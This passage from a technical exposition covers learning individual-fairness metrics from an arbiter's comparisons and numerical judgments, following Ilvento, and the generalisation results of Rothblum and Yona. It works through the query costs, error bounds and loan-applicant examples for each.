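For α = 0.01, which takes about 50 evenly spaced people, this is about 0.16, more than the distance between A and B. For α = 0.001, which takes about 500, it is about 0.02. The errors can go in either direction, so the result is not a submetric even with the right scale.

These results assume that all the answers are available, and a group of 1,000 people has about 498.5 million triplets. Most are redundant. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) shows that predicting the remaining answers well takes a number of random triplets proportional to kn log n, for n points in k dimensions. With 1,000 people and five dimensions, this is about 35,000 times a constant. According to *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019), having fewer triplets makes it easier to find an embedding that satisfies all the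 answers, but many different embeddings satisfy them. Matching the arbiter's answers is then weak evidence of having found the arbiter's metric. Choosing questions carefully can also reduce the number needed. Jamieson and Nowak studied this in 2011, and Arias-Castro later proved that comparisons involving a set of landmarks can recover the points with a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than the number of people.

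Even a perfect embedding might not give the fairness metric. Arias-Castro allows the dissimilarities between items to be an unknown increasing function of the distances between points, and the theorem recovers the points but not the function. If an arbiter's D relates to the embedding this way, the bank would also need to learn the function, which would take more than one real-valued answer.

A space of known size can set the scale of the distances. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies how to recover points on a sphere up to rotation and reflection, which leave every distance unchanged. Anyone using a sphere for a fairness metric would have to justify its radius.

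### Three sources of scale

The most direct remedy is to ask a few real-valued queries. Ilvento uses the arbiter's comparisons to order people by their distance from a representative, then asks the arbiter for the numerical distance at a few positions in that order.

Another possibility is to use the judges' errors. If 90% of judges say that A is closer to B than to C, the difference between the two distances is presumably larger than if 55% do. Jain and colleagues explain that recovering exact distances requires a known link between distances and the probability of each answer. In their main example, the probability that a judge calls a closer to b than to c is

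1 / (1 + exp(s(a, b) − s(a, c))),

where s is the squared distance. A 73% majority then means that the squared distances differ by 1, and a 55% majority that they differ by 0.2. Adding the same amount to every squared distance would leave these differences unchanged, but any one known distance settles the amount. Jain and colleagues show that Euclidean geometry can settle it too. Olson and colleagues use the same kind of formula, known as a Bradley-Terry model.

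This method depends on knowing how sensitive judges are to differences. Suppose the true fairness distances are D/10, so that the squared distances are 100 times smaller, but the judges are 100 times more sensitive than the formula assumes. They would then give each answer exactly as often as the formula predicts for D. Under other models, errors carry no information about scale. In the basic model of Tamuz and colleagues, the probability of choosing b is s(a, c) / (s(a, b) + s(a, c)), which stays the same when every distance doubles. The method also fails with an arbiter who never makes mistakes, because there are no errors to learn from.

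The remaining option is to ask about score gaps, which are already in the units the Lipschitz condition uses. Suppose the arbiter accepts a gap of 0.08 between A and B but calls a gap of 0.12 unfair. If the arbiter is applying the Lipschitz condition, D(A, B) is at least 0.08 and less than 0.12. The bank could start with the full range of 0 to 1, halve it with each question, and locate the distance to within 0.01 in seven questions.

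The accepted gap of 0.08 is a safe learned distance for A and B, and the arbiter's comparisons make it safe for every pair ranked as further apart, including B and C, and A and C. The true distances for those two pairs are 0.30 and 0.35, so using 0.08 for them would deny the bank much of the freedom that the arbiter allows. The bank could regain some of it by asking about gaps for pairs higher in the ranking.

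The judges need to see the scores for this to work. If they know only that A got the loan and B did not, they are judging a gap of 1, and calling it unfair shows only that D(A, B) is less than 1. They may also object to a gap for reasons other than similarity, such as B needing the loan more, and then their answers would not measure D.

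## Building a submetric for a fixed group of people

Ilvento's method uses comparisons to order people and a few numerical answers to set the scale. It applies to a group whose members are all known in advance, such as one year's applicants to a college. The designer chooses an error margin α, and the method produces a distance that never exceeds the arbiter's by more than α.

### Sorting people by distance

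The designer picks a representative r, and the arbiter answers triplet queries of the form "is r closer to x or to y?" Using these answers as its comparisons, a standard sorting algorithm can order the group from the person nearest r to the person furthest away.

Ilvento's algorithm inserts people one at a time into a list ordered by distance from a representative, nearest first. Suppose C is the representative, the list so far is E, F, G, B, H and I, and A is next. The designer starts near the middle and asks the arbiter whether C is closer to A or to G. The arbiter says G, so A belongs after G. The designer then compares A with H, and the arbiter says A is closer, so A belongs before H. For the third and last question, the designer compares A with B. The arbiter says B is closer, so A goes between B and H.

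Each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions, so inserting a person into a list of N people takes about log₂ N questions. For 1,000 people, this is about 10 questions per person inserted, or 10,000 in all. Ilvento writes the total as O(N log N), which omits constant factors.

No other sorting method can do much better. The 999 people besides the representative have 999! possible orders, and one answer may rule out only half of the orders that remain, so any method needs at least 8,520 answers in the worst case. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) likewise compares merge sort, another common algorithm that takes fewer than n log n comparisons, with the theoretical minimum of log(n!).

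### Turning the order into distances

The list shows that A is further from C than B is, but not by how much. To find out, the designer asks real-valued queries about a few people in the list, beginning with the first and last. If their distances from the representative differ by more than α, the designer splits the list in half and repeats the process on each half. If they differ by α or less, everyone in that range is assigned the first person's distance.

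With α = 0.10, the list of eight applicants needs splitting, because C is at distance zero from itself and the arbiter puts I at 0.60. The first half runs from C to G, whom the arbiter puts at 0.08. This is within the margin, so all four people get a label of zero, and the arbiter doesn't have to judge E or F. The second half runs from B at 0.30 to I at 0.60, so it splits again, into B with A and H with I. Each of these pairs spans less than 0.10.

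| Applicant | Distance from C | Did the arbiter give a number? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | Not needed | 0 |
| E | 0.02 | No | 0 |
| F | 0.05 | No | 0 |
| G | 0.08 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 |
| A | 0.35 | Yes | 0.30 |
| H | 0.52 | Yes | 0.52 |
| I | 0.60 | Yes | 0.52 |

The learned distance between two people is the difference between their labels. A and B have the same label, so their learned distance is zero, although the arbiter puts them 0.10 apart. The learned distance between G and B is 0.30. Their distances from C differ by only 0.22, so the arbiter could put them 0.22 apart, which would make the learned distance 0.08 too large.

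The overestimate is at most α. Each label is between 0 and α below the person's true distance from r, so the difference between two labels exceeds the difference between the two true distances by at most α. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the true distances is at most D(x, y).

### How many numbers the arbiter must give

With eight people, the arbiter still gave five numbers out of a possible seven, but the saving grows with the size of the group. Suppose 1,000 people are spread evenly between distances 0 and 1 from the representative, and α is 0.05. After five rounds of splitting, there are 32 ranges that each span about 0.03, and the arbiter has given about 60 numbers instead of 999.

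The arbiter may have to give more numbers when people fall into tight clusters with gaps between them. A range that contains a gap wider than α spans more than α even if few people are in it, so the designer must keep halving it until the gap falls between two ranges. With 1,000 people and α at 0.05, there can be up to 19 such gaps, and the arbiter may have to give about 250 numbers. Ilvento regards such cases as pathological and expects few of these splits when distances vary more smoothly.

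Ilvento states the bound as O(max{1/α, log N}) but treats 1/α as a constant in the proof. If α shrinks as N grows, the worst case is closer to (1/α) log N, since there may be nearly 1/α gaps and each can take about log N rounds to isolate.

In the evenly spread case, about 10,000 comparisons replace about 940 numbers, so the exchange saves effort only if giving a number takes the arbiter more than ten times as much effort as making a comparison. Ilvento does not estimate this ratio. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, people took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long to give numbers as to compare, which would not be enough. The better argument for the exchange is that an arbiter can keep 60 numbers consistent more easily than 999. Several arbiters can also share the comparisons if they agree with one another.

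### Several representatives

The designer can use several representatives by repeating the procedure for each one and taking the largest learned distance for each pair. But the number of numerical answers needed then grows in proportion to the number of representatives.

Ilvento uses quad queries to reduce the number of distances the arbiter must give as numbers. Suppose r and s are representatives and the arbiter has already sorted everyone by distance from each. The designer merges the two lists into a single list of representative-person pairs by asking questions such as "Which is further apart, r and x or s and y?" The designer splits and labels this list as before, then separates the labels by representative. For a set R of |R| representatives and a fixed α, the arbiter gives O(log(|R|N)) numbers and answers about |R|N log|R| quad queries.

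With three representatives and 1,000 evenly spread people, the merged list still takes about 60 numbers, compared with about 180 for three separate lists. Merging takes about 4,800 quad queries, or 40 for every number saved. This rate is even worse than the one for triplets, and it gets worse with more representatives. Unless numerical judgments are extremely hard, a designer with a few representatives would do better to label each list separately.

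### An arbiter who can say "too close to call"

So far the arbiter has had to detect any difference, however small. But psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people cannot reliably tell which of two stimuli is stronger unless they differ by some minimum amount, called the just noticeable difference.

Ilvento therefore describes a second model, with two fixed thresholds. If two distances differ by α_L or less, the arbiter says that the comparison is too close to call. If they differ by α_H or more, the arbiter gives the right answer. If the difference is between α_L and α_H, the arbiter may do either. The arbiter's numerical answers may also be too high or too low by any amount less than α_H.

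Sorting takes fewer queries when the arbiter cannot tell some people apart. If the arbiter cannot distinguish a new person from someone already in the list, the designer adds the new person to that person's group instead of to the list. Everyone in the list is then more than α_L from everyone else in it, so the list can hold only about 1/α_L people, however many people are being sorted. The arbiter answers O(N log(1/α_L)) triplet queries and gives O(1/α_L) numbers, one for each person in the list. Everyone else takes the number of the listed person whose group they joined.

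Reusing one person's label for another increases the error. A label may already be off by up to α_H, and reusing it may add another α_H. A learned distance is the difference between two such labels, so it can be off by up to 4α_H.

| | Coarse arbiter | Fine arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| α_L | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| α_H | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Longest possible list | 20 | 100 |
| Triplet queries for 1,000 people, at most | 5,000 | 7,000 |
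| Largest error in a learned distance | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The coarse arbiter's answers are of little use to a bank. Even if the learned distances between A, B and C equaled the true ones of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.35, subtracting 0.40 for safety would reduce all three to zero. Asking the arbiter more numerical questions would not solve the problem, because even if the arbiter gave a number for everyone, the difference between two of those numbers could still be wrong by almost 2α_H, or 0.20.

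Letting the judge decline to answer is still valuable, because small mistakes can accumulate when the judge must always choose. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies such a judge, whose answer may be wrong whenever two values are within δ of each other. Suppose a list of n items is in reverse order and each item differs from its neighbour by δ. Bubble sort, which compares only neighbours, may leave the list unchanged, with the first and last items (n − 1)δ out of order. Merge sort has a worst-case error of at least δ log₂ n, which is about 10δ for 1,000 people.

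Ajtai and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can guarantee an error below 2δ, because the judge might say that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, which leaves no way to tell the three apart. They also gave a method that achieves 2δ with at most 4n^(3/2) comparisons, and showed that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 1,000 people, their method needs at most about 126,000 comparisons, compared with 5,000 for the coarse arbiter who can decline to answer.

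### How many representatives are enough

A learned distance falls short of the true distance by at most twice the distance from the representative to the nearer of the two people, so the designer wants most people to have a representative close by. Ilvento calls a set of representatives a γ-net for part of the group if every ball of radius γ that contains a person from that part also contains a representative. Each person in that part then has a representative within γ, so the learned distance between that person and anyone else in the group falls short by at most 2γ.

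Whether a loss of 2γ matters depends on how far apart the two people are. A pair keeps at least a share c of its distance D if D − 2γ ≥ cD, or equivalently if

D ≥ 2γ / (1 − c).

For example, if γ is 0.1 and c is one half, pairs at least 0.4 apart keep at least half of their true distance. Ilvento calls a metric (p, ζ)-diffuse if at least a share p of pairs are ζ or more apart. If the representatives form a γ-net for everyone and the metric is (p, 2γ/(1 − c))-diffuse, then for at least a share p of pairs, the largest learned distance is at least c times the true distance.

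A small γ does not guarantee a useful metric. If the applicants fall into two small, widely separated clusters, two representatives may form a γ-net, and distances between the clusters will be nearly right. But distances within each cluster could shrink to zero, and a bank would then have to treat everyone in a cluster alike.

The net may also cover only a share w of the group. Neither person is covered in (1 − w)² of all pairs. In the worst case, every one of these pairs would otherwise have kept enough distance, so the guarantee falls from p to p − (1 − w)².

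It remains to find the representatives. Ilvento's general answer is to choose them at random, which works best where people are densely packed. A metric is (γ, a, b)-dense if a share a of people each have at least a share b of the population within distance γ. Lemma 6 of the paper says that

(1/b) ln(1/(bδ))

random representatives are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to preserve a share c of the distance for a share p − (1 − a)² of pairs, where p is now the share of pairs at least 6γ/(1 − c) apart. The size of the group does not appear in the formula.

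The formula comes from bounding the chance that the representatives miss a neighbourhood. A random representative misses the neighbourhood of a given person in the dense part with probability at most 1 − b, so all m miss it with probability at most (1 − b)^m, which is no more than e^(−bm). At most 1/b of these neighbourhoods can fit without overlapping, so the chance of missing at least one of them is at most (1/b)e^(−bm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

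The maximum loss rises from 2γ to 6γ because neighbourhoods usually overlap. Ilvento's proof uses a set of non-overlapping neighbourhoods, chosen so that every other neighbourhood overlaps at least one of them. A person whose own neighbourhood is not in the set is within γ of somebody in the overlap, who is within 2γ of a representative. The proof therefore guarantees only a representative within 3γ, and a loss of at most 6γ.

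### Testing the lemma on Ilvento's example

Ilvento illustrates these definitions with a made-up population of points in a unit square, using straight-line distance. With γ at 0.1, 31% of the points have at least 4% of the population nearby, so a is 0.31 and b is 0.04. The paper also reports that 88% of pairs are at least 0.4 apart. A perfect net would therefore preserve at least half of the distance for those pairs.

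Ilvento does not put these numbers into Lemma 6. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives 25 × ln 500, or 156 representatives. But to preserve half of the distance, a pair would have to be at least 6 × 0.1/0.5 = 1.2 apart, and Ilvento's metrics go no higher than 1. The lemma therefore guarantees nothing. (The diagonal of the square is 1.41, so some raw distances could exceed 1.2. But more than 47.6% of pairs would have to be that far apart before the lemma guaranteed anything, and almost everyone would then be near one of two opposite corners.)

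The lemma fails here because its proof is loose, and 156 random representatives do much better. Each person in the dense part has less than a 0.2% chance of having no representative within 0.1, so on average the representatives miss less than 0.2% of the dense part. With probability at least 95%, they miss no more than 3.5% of it. In that case, they cover at least 29.9% of the population at the original distance of 0.1, so at least 88% − (70.1%)², or about 39%, of pairs keep half of their distance.

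Choosing representatives deliberately is better still. Ilvento suggests passing over candidates who are close to existing representatives, but doesn't work out how many representatives this would take. Once the arbiter has sorted and labelled everyone by distance from the existing representatives, the designer knows, apart from rounding, who is still more than 0.1 from all of them, and can choose any of those people next. The net is complete when nobody is left. In the square this takes at most 154 representatives, because circles of radius 0.05 around them cannot overlap and must all fit inside a square with sides of 1.1. That many representatives, chosen this way, guarantee the full 88%, and a clustered population would need fewer.

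Ilvento considers a greedier strategy, which chooses as each new representative the person who would cover the most additional people. But the designer does not yet know the candidates' distances from other people, so some choices could be poor. Quad queries could help by comparing a candidate's distances from a few people with the distance between a pair already known to be about γ apart. Ilvento leaves the analysis of such methods open.

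Experience with similarity search suggests that choosing representatives carefully has limited benefit. Search engines for similar items use reference points called pivots, which work like representatives, to rule out items without measuring every distance. According to *Curse of Dimensionality in Pivot-based Indexes* (2009), choosing pivots well moderately reduces the number of distance computations, and the advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

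### What the questions cost in hours

For 1,000 people, one representative requires about 10,000 triplet queries, and 156 representatives require about 1.6 million. Ilvento does not estimate how long the queries would take, which depends heavily on what the arbiter has to look at.

| Assumed speed | One representative | 156 representatives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in two minutes, as for letters and neckties | 7 hours | 1,000 hours |
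| 330 in 30 to 60 minutes, as for pictures of objects | 15 to 30 hours | 2,400 to 4,700 hours |
| One a minute, as a guess for loan files | 170 hours | 26,000 hours |

The highest speed comes from Tamuz and colleagues' experiments. The middle speed comes from *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, in which each participant judged 330 triplets and was told to set aside 30 to 60 minutes.

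Using one representative is practical for a bank, but 1.6 million comparisons are more than three times the number of pairs in the group. If every question took equally long, the arbiter could state all the distances in less than a third of the time, and the bank would have the fairness metric itself instead of a submetric. With this many representatives, comparisons save time only if each takes less than a third as long as stating a distance. Comparisons become more favorable for larger groups, because the number of pairs grows with the square of N while the number of triplet queries grows only slightly faster than N.

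Psychologists have collected judgments on this scale. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) gathered 4.70 million answers about pictures of 1,854 objects by asking which of three objects was the odd one out. They needed 12,340 participants, whereas Ilvento's main results assume one arbiter or several who always agree. When they repeated a question to the same person after 16 to 20 other questions, they got the same answer about 86% of the time. When they put the same question to different people, only about 68% of the answers matched the most common one. With answers this inconsistent, a sorting algorithm that treats each one as final would put some people in the wrong place.

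Money is less of an obstacle if anyone can be a judge. In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) priced a triplet judgment about the taste of food at one cent, or about 1.4 cents with fees and attention checks. At that rate, 1.6 million judgments would cost about $22,000. A qualified loan officer or admissions tutor would charge far more.

Wilber and colleagues also found a cheaper way to collect triplets. They showed workers a reference picture beside a grid of 16 others and asked them to pick the four most similar to it. Each of the four is closer to the reference picture than each of the other 12, so one screen yields 48 triplets. The method suits Ilvento's algorithm, since the representative could be the reference picture.

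The grid saves less work than it appears to, however. There are only 1,820 ways to choose four pictures from 16, so a screen provides no more information than 11 well-chosen comparisons. Sorting 1,000 people this way would take at least 787 screens showing about 12,600 files in total, while inserting people one at a time involves opening about 10,000. The grid is clearly faster for pictures of food, which workers take in at a glance, but for loan files it would reduce the number of clicks without reducing the reading.

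### Using what is known about the metric

Ilvento describes the guarantees as conservative and says the aim was to show that positive results are possible. The calculation uses the worst case for which pairs the net misses, and it ignores that distances to the representatives themselves are almost fully preserved. A designer who already has a set of representatives could instead use a sample to measure how many pairs keep enough of their distance.

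The designer can use even fewer queries if the metric has a known structure. Suppose the designer knows that the arbiter's distances are straight-line distances in two dimensions, but not what the dimensions are. Three representatives who do not lie on one line are then enough. The designer can work out each person's position from their distances to all three, then calculate every other distance from the positions. For 1,000 people, this takes about 30,000 triplet queries instead of 1.6 million.

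For example, suppose the representatives are at (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0), and two other people are at (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1). The first two representatives are each equally far from both people, so neither helps to distinguish them. The two people's distances from the third representative are 0.95 and 0.32. The learned distance is the largest difference across the representatives, 0.63, while the true distance is 0.80.

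The calculation is exact only if the distances it uses are exact. Rounded distances place each person somewhere in a region, which may consist of separate pieces. Ilvento therefore uses the smallest distance between two people's possible positions, which avoids overestimates but loses some of the advantage. A wrong assumption about the structure is more serious, because calculated distances could then be too large by an unknown amount.

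A weaker assumption can still improve on the largest difference. *Ptolemaic Indexing* (2009) uses Ptolemy's inequality, which relates the six distances among any four points and holds for straight-line distance in any number of dimensions. For two representatives r and s, it implies that D(u, v) is at least

|D(r, u) D(s, v) − D(s, u) D(r, v)| / D(r, s).

In the example, the representatives at (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0) give 0.75, which is closer to the true 0.80 than the 0.63 from single representatives. The designer does not need to know the number of dimensions. If the arbiter's metric obeys the inequality and the answers are exact, the result is a submetric.

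## Extending the guarantee to people nobody has judged

A bank that has sorted last year's 1,000 applicants has no similarity judgments about J, who applies this year. The arbiter could place J in each representative's list with about 10 comparisons, but 156 representatives would require about 1,560 comparisons for J alone. Ilvento therefore trains classifiers on the arbiter's answers about a sample of people and uses them to estimate a new person's distance from each representative.

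The goal is a learned distance D′ that is rarely much too large. For two people u and v drawn at random from the population,

Pr[D′(u, v) − D(u, v) ≥ α] ≤ ε,

and the procedure may fail to achieve this with probability at most δ. When the whole group was known in advance, no learned distance was more than α too large. Now a share ε of pairs can break that limit, and the errors in that share can be of any size.

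### Estimating a distance from yes-or-no answers

Ilvento breaks the problem into yes-or-no questions of the form "is u within distance t of the representative r?" The threshold function for r and t equals 1 if D(r, u) ≤ t and 0 otherwise. For each pair of r and t, the designer trains a classifier to predict this value from a person's file. The training examples come from people the arbiter has sorted and labelled, and the same labelled sample can be used for every threshold of a given representative.

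Suppose C is the representative, the thresholds are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and J is 0.35 from C. The classifiers should output "no" for the four thresholds up to 0.3 and "yes" for the other six. But classifiers make mistakes, so their outputs may contradict one another. If only the classifier for 0.7 is wrong, its "no" implies that J is more than 0.7 from C, while the "yes" for 0.4 implies that J is within 0.4.

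A rule called LinearVote settles such conflicts by choosing the threshold that agrees with the most answers. If h_t(u) is the answer for threshold t, written as 1 or 0, the score of a candidate threshold s is

Σ_{t < s} (1 − h_t(u)) + Σ_{t ≥ s} h_t(u).

Despite the mistake at 0.7, the candidate 0.4 matches nine of the ten answers, and no other candidate matches more than eight. J's label is therefore 0.4, as it would be without the mistake. A mistake at 0.4 would move the label one step, to 0.5.

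Ilvento describes the label as the true distance rounded down, but the printed formula rounds it up. The guarantee holds either way. The learned distance is again the difference between two people's labels. Rounding can make it too large by at most the widest gap between thresholds, which is 0.1 here. The designer computes this difference for each representative and uses the largest.

### What the assumption hides

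The method assumes that every representative has a fixed set of thresholds, including zero, whose threshold functions are efficiently learnable. With enough examples, training can then push each classifier's error below any level the designer chooses, whatever the population looks like. Ilvento is deliberately vague about how a file represents a person, and treats all such questions as part of this assumption.

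The hardest cases may be those in which the arbiter's judgment depends on information missing from the classifier's data. Ilvento mentions a college applicant who took a year away from school. An arbiter could find out whether the reason was illness or a suspension, and would judge the two very differently. If the data record only the missing year, the classifier cannot distinguish them. Suppose 2% of applicants have such a gap, half for each reason, their files are otherwise alike, and a threshold falls between the two kinds. Any classifier for that threshold will then be wrong about at least 1% of all applicants, however many examples it is trained on.

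Ilvento relates this to Friedler and colleagues' distinction between the qualities that matter for a decision, such as grit or talent, and the recorded features. The arbiter translates between the two. A classifier can learn the translation only if the recorded features contain enough information to reproduce it.

The learnable thresholds may also be irregularly spaced, as Ilvento expects in practice. If training works for thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 but for none in between, learned distances may be 0.4 too large. Any other way of estimating distances from a representative can replace the classifiers, as long as large errors are rare.

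### The error budget

Theorem 7 in Ilvento's paper puts these pieces together. Half of the failure probability δ covers the risk that the random representatives miss a neighbourhood, and the other half covers the risk that training fails for some classifier. The error share ε is divided equally among the classifiers. With |R| representatives and |T| thresholds, each classifier may be wrong about at most a share

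ε / (2|R||T|)

of people. The 2 is there because a learned distance involves two people, and a mistake about either one can spoil it. If no classifier is wrong about either person, the learned distance is too large by at most the widest gap between thresholds.

Ilvento does not work through an example, but 156 representatives and 10 thresholds would give 1,560 classifiers. If ε is 0.05, each classifier can be wrong about at most 1 person in 62,400. Being wrong about the applicants with a missing year would exceed that limit by a factor of more than 600.

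Even to check with 95% confidence that such a classifier errs on no more than 1 person in 62,400, a designer would have to test it on about 187,000 people and find no mistakes. Doing this for every representative would require the arbiter to judge about 29 million distances.

The error budget is so tight because the proof allows for the worst case, in which no two classifiers are wrong about the same person. If they were all wrong about the same people, each could err on 1 person in 40. The actual overlap is probably somewhere between these extremes, since many classifiers are likely to get the same unusual file wrong. The proof also doesn't account for the mistakes that LinearVote corrects.

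A designer who doesn't need a proof in advance can test the result of training. Ilvento suggests setting aside some of the arbiter's judgments to measure the error in the learned distance. Suppose the arbiter states the distances for 59 random pairs of people that the designer did not use in training. If no learned distance exceeds the arbiter's by more than α, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all pairs have an error that large. The test needs far fewer questions than 29 million, but it cannot guarantee beforehand that training will succeed.

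The same test can measure how much of the true distance the learned metric preserves, which is useful because the theorem guarantees little about this. With a neighbourhood radius of 0.1 and thresholds 0.1 apart, the theorem guarantees that half the distance between two people is preserved only if they are at least (0.6 + 0.1)/0.5 = 1.4 apart, but no distance exceeds 1. The earlier result for people the arbiter had judged already required a distance of 1.2.

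An imprecise arbiter weakens the guarantee further. In Ilvento's model of an arbiter who can say "too close to call", the spacing between thresholds must be more than twice the largest error in the arbiter's numbers, and learned distances for new people may be too large by up to four times that spacing. If the arbiter's numbers are off by up to 0.02, the thresholds must be more than 0.04 apart, so the limit on overestimates for new people is above 0.16, compared with 0.08 for people the arbiter had judged. With the coarse arbiter, whose errors reach 0.10, the limit for new people is above 0.80, which protects almost nobody.

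### Fair treatment for most pairs

A bank with a learned distance still has to train its loan classifier on a sample of applicants, and the classifier may treat new applicants less fairly than it treated the sample. Rothblum and Yona studied this second step on the assumption that the metric is known. Their standard, approximate metric fairness, requires that for two random people u and v with scores p(u) and p(v),

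Pr[|p(u) − p(v)| > D(u, v) + σ] ≤ η.

At most a share η of pairs may exceed their limit by more than the slack σ. (Rothblum and Yona write α for the share and γ for the slack.)

A classifier can treat every pair in a sample fairly and still discriminate against a very small group that has no members in the sample, so exact fairness does not carry over to the wider population. Approximate fairness does, and the proof resembles the reasoning behind an opinion poll. A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, but these are not independent, since each person belongs to 999 of them. Rothblum and Yona therefore split the sample into 500 pairs that share no members and count violations among those.

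The number of people required grows with the inverse square of the extra share of violations the designer will tolerate and with the inverse square of the extra slack, so halving both multiplies the sample by 16. It also grows with the flexibility of the classifiers, because a flexible classifier can fit the sample by accident. The constants are so large that if both tolerances are 0.05 and the chance of failure is 5%, the paper's formula requires about a billion people before it adds anything for flexibility. The result is valuable as proof that fairness generalises at all, but a bank would do better to test its finished classifier on new pairs.

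Rothblum and Yona also wanted the classifier to be accurate, and call the combined goal probably approximately correct and fair learning. A learner with unlimited computing time can achieve it with about as many examples as ordinary learning needs, for any class of classifiers whose flexibility is bounded. Finding the best classifier quickly is harder, because counting violations makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

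They instead limit the average size of the violations. If scores exceed their limits by no more than ησ on average, then at most a share η of pairs can exceed them by more than σ. If η and σ are both 0.05, the average excess must be at most 0.0025. This gives an efficient algorithm for linear predictors, whose scores rise steadily with a weighted sum of a person's features. However, the algorithm is guaranteed to match only the accuracy of the best predictor that satisfies a much stricter rule, for example one under which at most 0.15% of pairs exceed their limits by more than 0.001.

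A second algorithm handles logistic predictors, whose scores can rise sharply around a cut-off. Its running time is polynomial if the steepness is fixed, but grows exponentially with the steepness. If the scores climb from 0.1 to 0.9 over about a fifth of the input range and every error tolerance is 0.2, the sample size in the theorem is more than 10^58.

### Why exact fairness is hard to learn

Tolerating some unfair pairs also removes a computational obstacle. Rothblum and Yona prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee exact fairness under every metric and still find an accurate classifier whenever a fair one exists. Their proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

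The proof uses two kinds of metric that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, even with a full description of the metric. In the first kind, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so fairness imposes no constraint, and a very simple rule classifies everyone correctly. In the second kind, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance zero who should receive the opposite decision. Exact fairness forces the two to have the same score, so any fair classifier has an average error of one half. An efficient algorithm cannot tell which kind of metric it has been given, so it has to allow for hidden counterparts and does little better than guessing even when there are none.

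Rothblum and Yona call these metrics "arguably contrived". The result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but one may still exist for the metrics people would choose.

Approximate fairness avoids the problem because counterparts make up a negligible share of pairs. In a population of a million, only about one pair in a million consists of counterparts. But this means a bank could approve one member of every such pair and refuse the other, and still treat 99.9999% of pairs fairly, even though every applicant would have an exact equal who got the opposite answer.

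### How the errors add

A bank that trains its classifier on a learned distance makes both kinds of error. Suppose D′ is at most α too large for all but a share ε of pairs, and the classifier exceeds D′ by at most σ for all but a share η. For every pair outside both shares,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D′(u, v) + σ ≤ D(u, v) + α + σ.

The slacks add up to α + σ. In the worst case the two sets of bad pairs do not overlap, so the share of unprotected pairs is ε + η. The two procedures' failure probabilities also add.

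With thresholds 0.10 apart, a slack of 0.05 and both shares at 5%, the gap between two people's scores exceeds its true limit by at most 0.15 for 90% of pairs. The arbiter puts A and B 0.10 apart, so their scores could differ by 0.25. The bank could give A a 70% chance of a loan and B a 45% chance, and the pair would still count as protected.

Subtracting α from every learned distance removes the first slack but, as usual, also pushes small distances to zero. It does not reduce ε, the share of unprotected pairs, because the errors on those pairs may be larger than α. Training the loan classifier more carefully can't reduce ε either, because the errors are already in the distances it trains on.

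Both results also concern random pairs from the population that supplied the samples. If the bank starts advertising in a new city, neither result covers the people who apply from there.

### What "most pairs" permits

The definitions don't require an error allowance of 5% of pairs to be spread evenly across the population. A group that makes up a share g of the population takes part in a share 2g − g² of all pairs. For a group of 2.5%, this is 4.9%, so the allowance could cover every comparison that involves its members. Among 40,000 loan applicants, that would leave 1,000 without any protection.

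| Group's share of the population | Pairs that include a member | Share of those pairs that 5% of all pairs could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 19% | 26% |
| 20% | 36% | 14% |

Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their standard does not protect individuals or small groups. They prove that if a classifier treats a share η of pairs unfairly, then at most a share η₁ of people can be treated unfairly in more than a share η₂ of their comparisons, for any η₁ and η₂ whose product is at least η. If η is 5%, for instance, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly in more than half of their comparisons. The bound covers every group, including groups nobody considered when training the classifier.

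They argue that larger groups are protected on average from being treated differently from similar people outside the group. The table, which makes this look reasonable, counts comparisons with everyone, and most of those are with dissimilar people. Suppose a group is 10% of the population and each member is similar to a fifth of the people outside it. Pairs of a member and a similar outsider then make up only 3.6% of all pairs. A bank could treat all of these pairs unfairly and stay within its 5% allowance.

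The problem can arise without a disadvantaged group. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over a unit square, with straight-line distance as the fairness metric, and the bank tosses a coin to give each applicant a score of 0.40 or 0.59. The only unfairly treated pairs are those less than 0.19 apart with different scores. These are half of the pairs that close together, but only about 4.8% of all pairs, so the bank passes a 5% test with no slack even though it sets people's chances at random.

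Individual fairness mainly concerns similar people, and in this example only a small minority of pairs are similar. An auditor could ask for the share of violations among close pairs instead of all pairs. But if the auditor has only a learned distance, some close pairs will look distant, and the audit will miss them.

Errors in a learned distance may well concentrate in this way. If a group makes up 2.5% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of its members, which gives a classifier little to learn from about that group. Ilvento warns against assuming that errors are randomly distributed when combining estimates from several representatives.

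### Guarantees for sets of comparisons

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, address the concentration of errors by choosing in advance which sets of pairs to protect. They call such a set a comparison. One might contain all the pairs of a self-employed applicant and a salaried applicant with the same income. For every set S in the collection, the classifier must satisfy

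average of |p(u) − p(v)| over S ≤ average of D(u, v) over S + τ,

where τ is a small slack. The authors call this metric multifairness. If each set contained a single pair, it would be individual fairness with a slack of τ.

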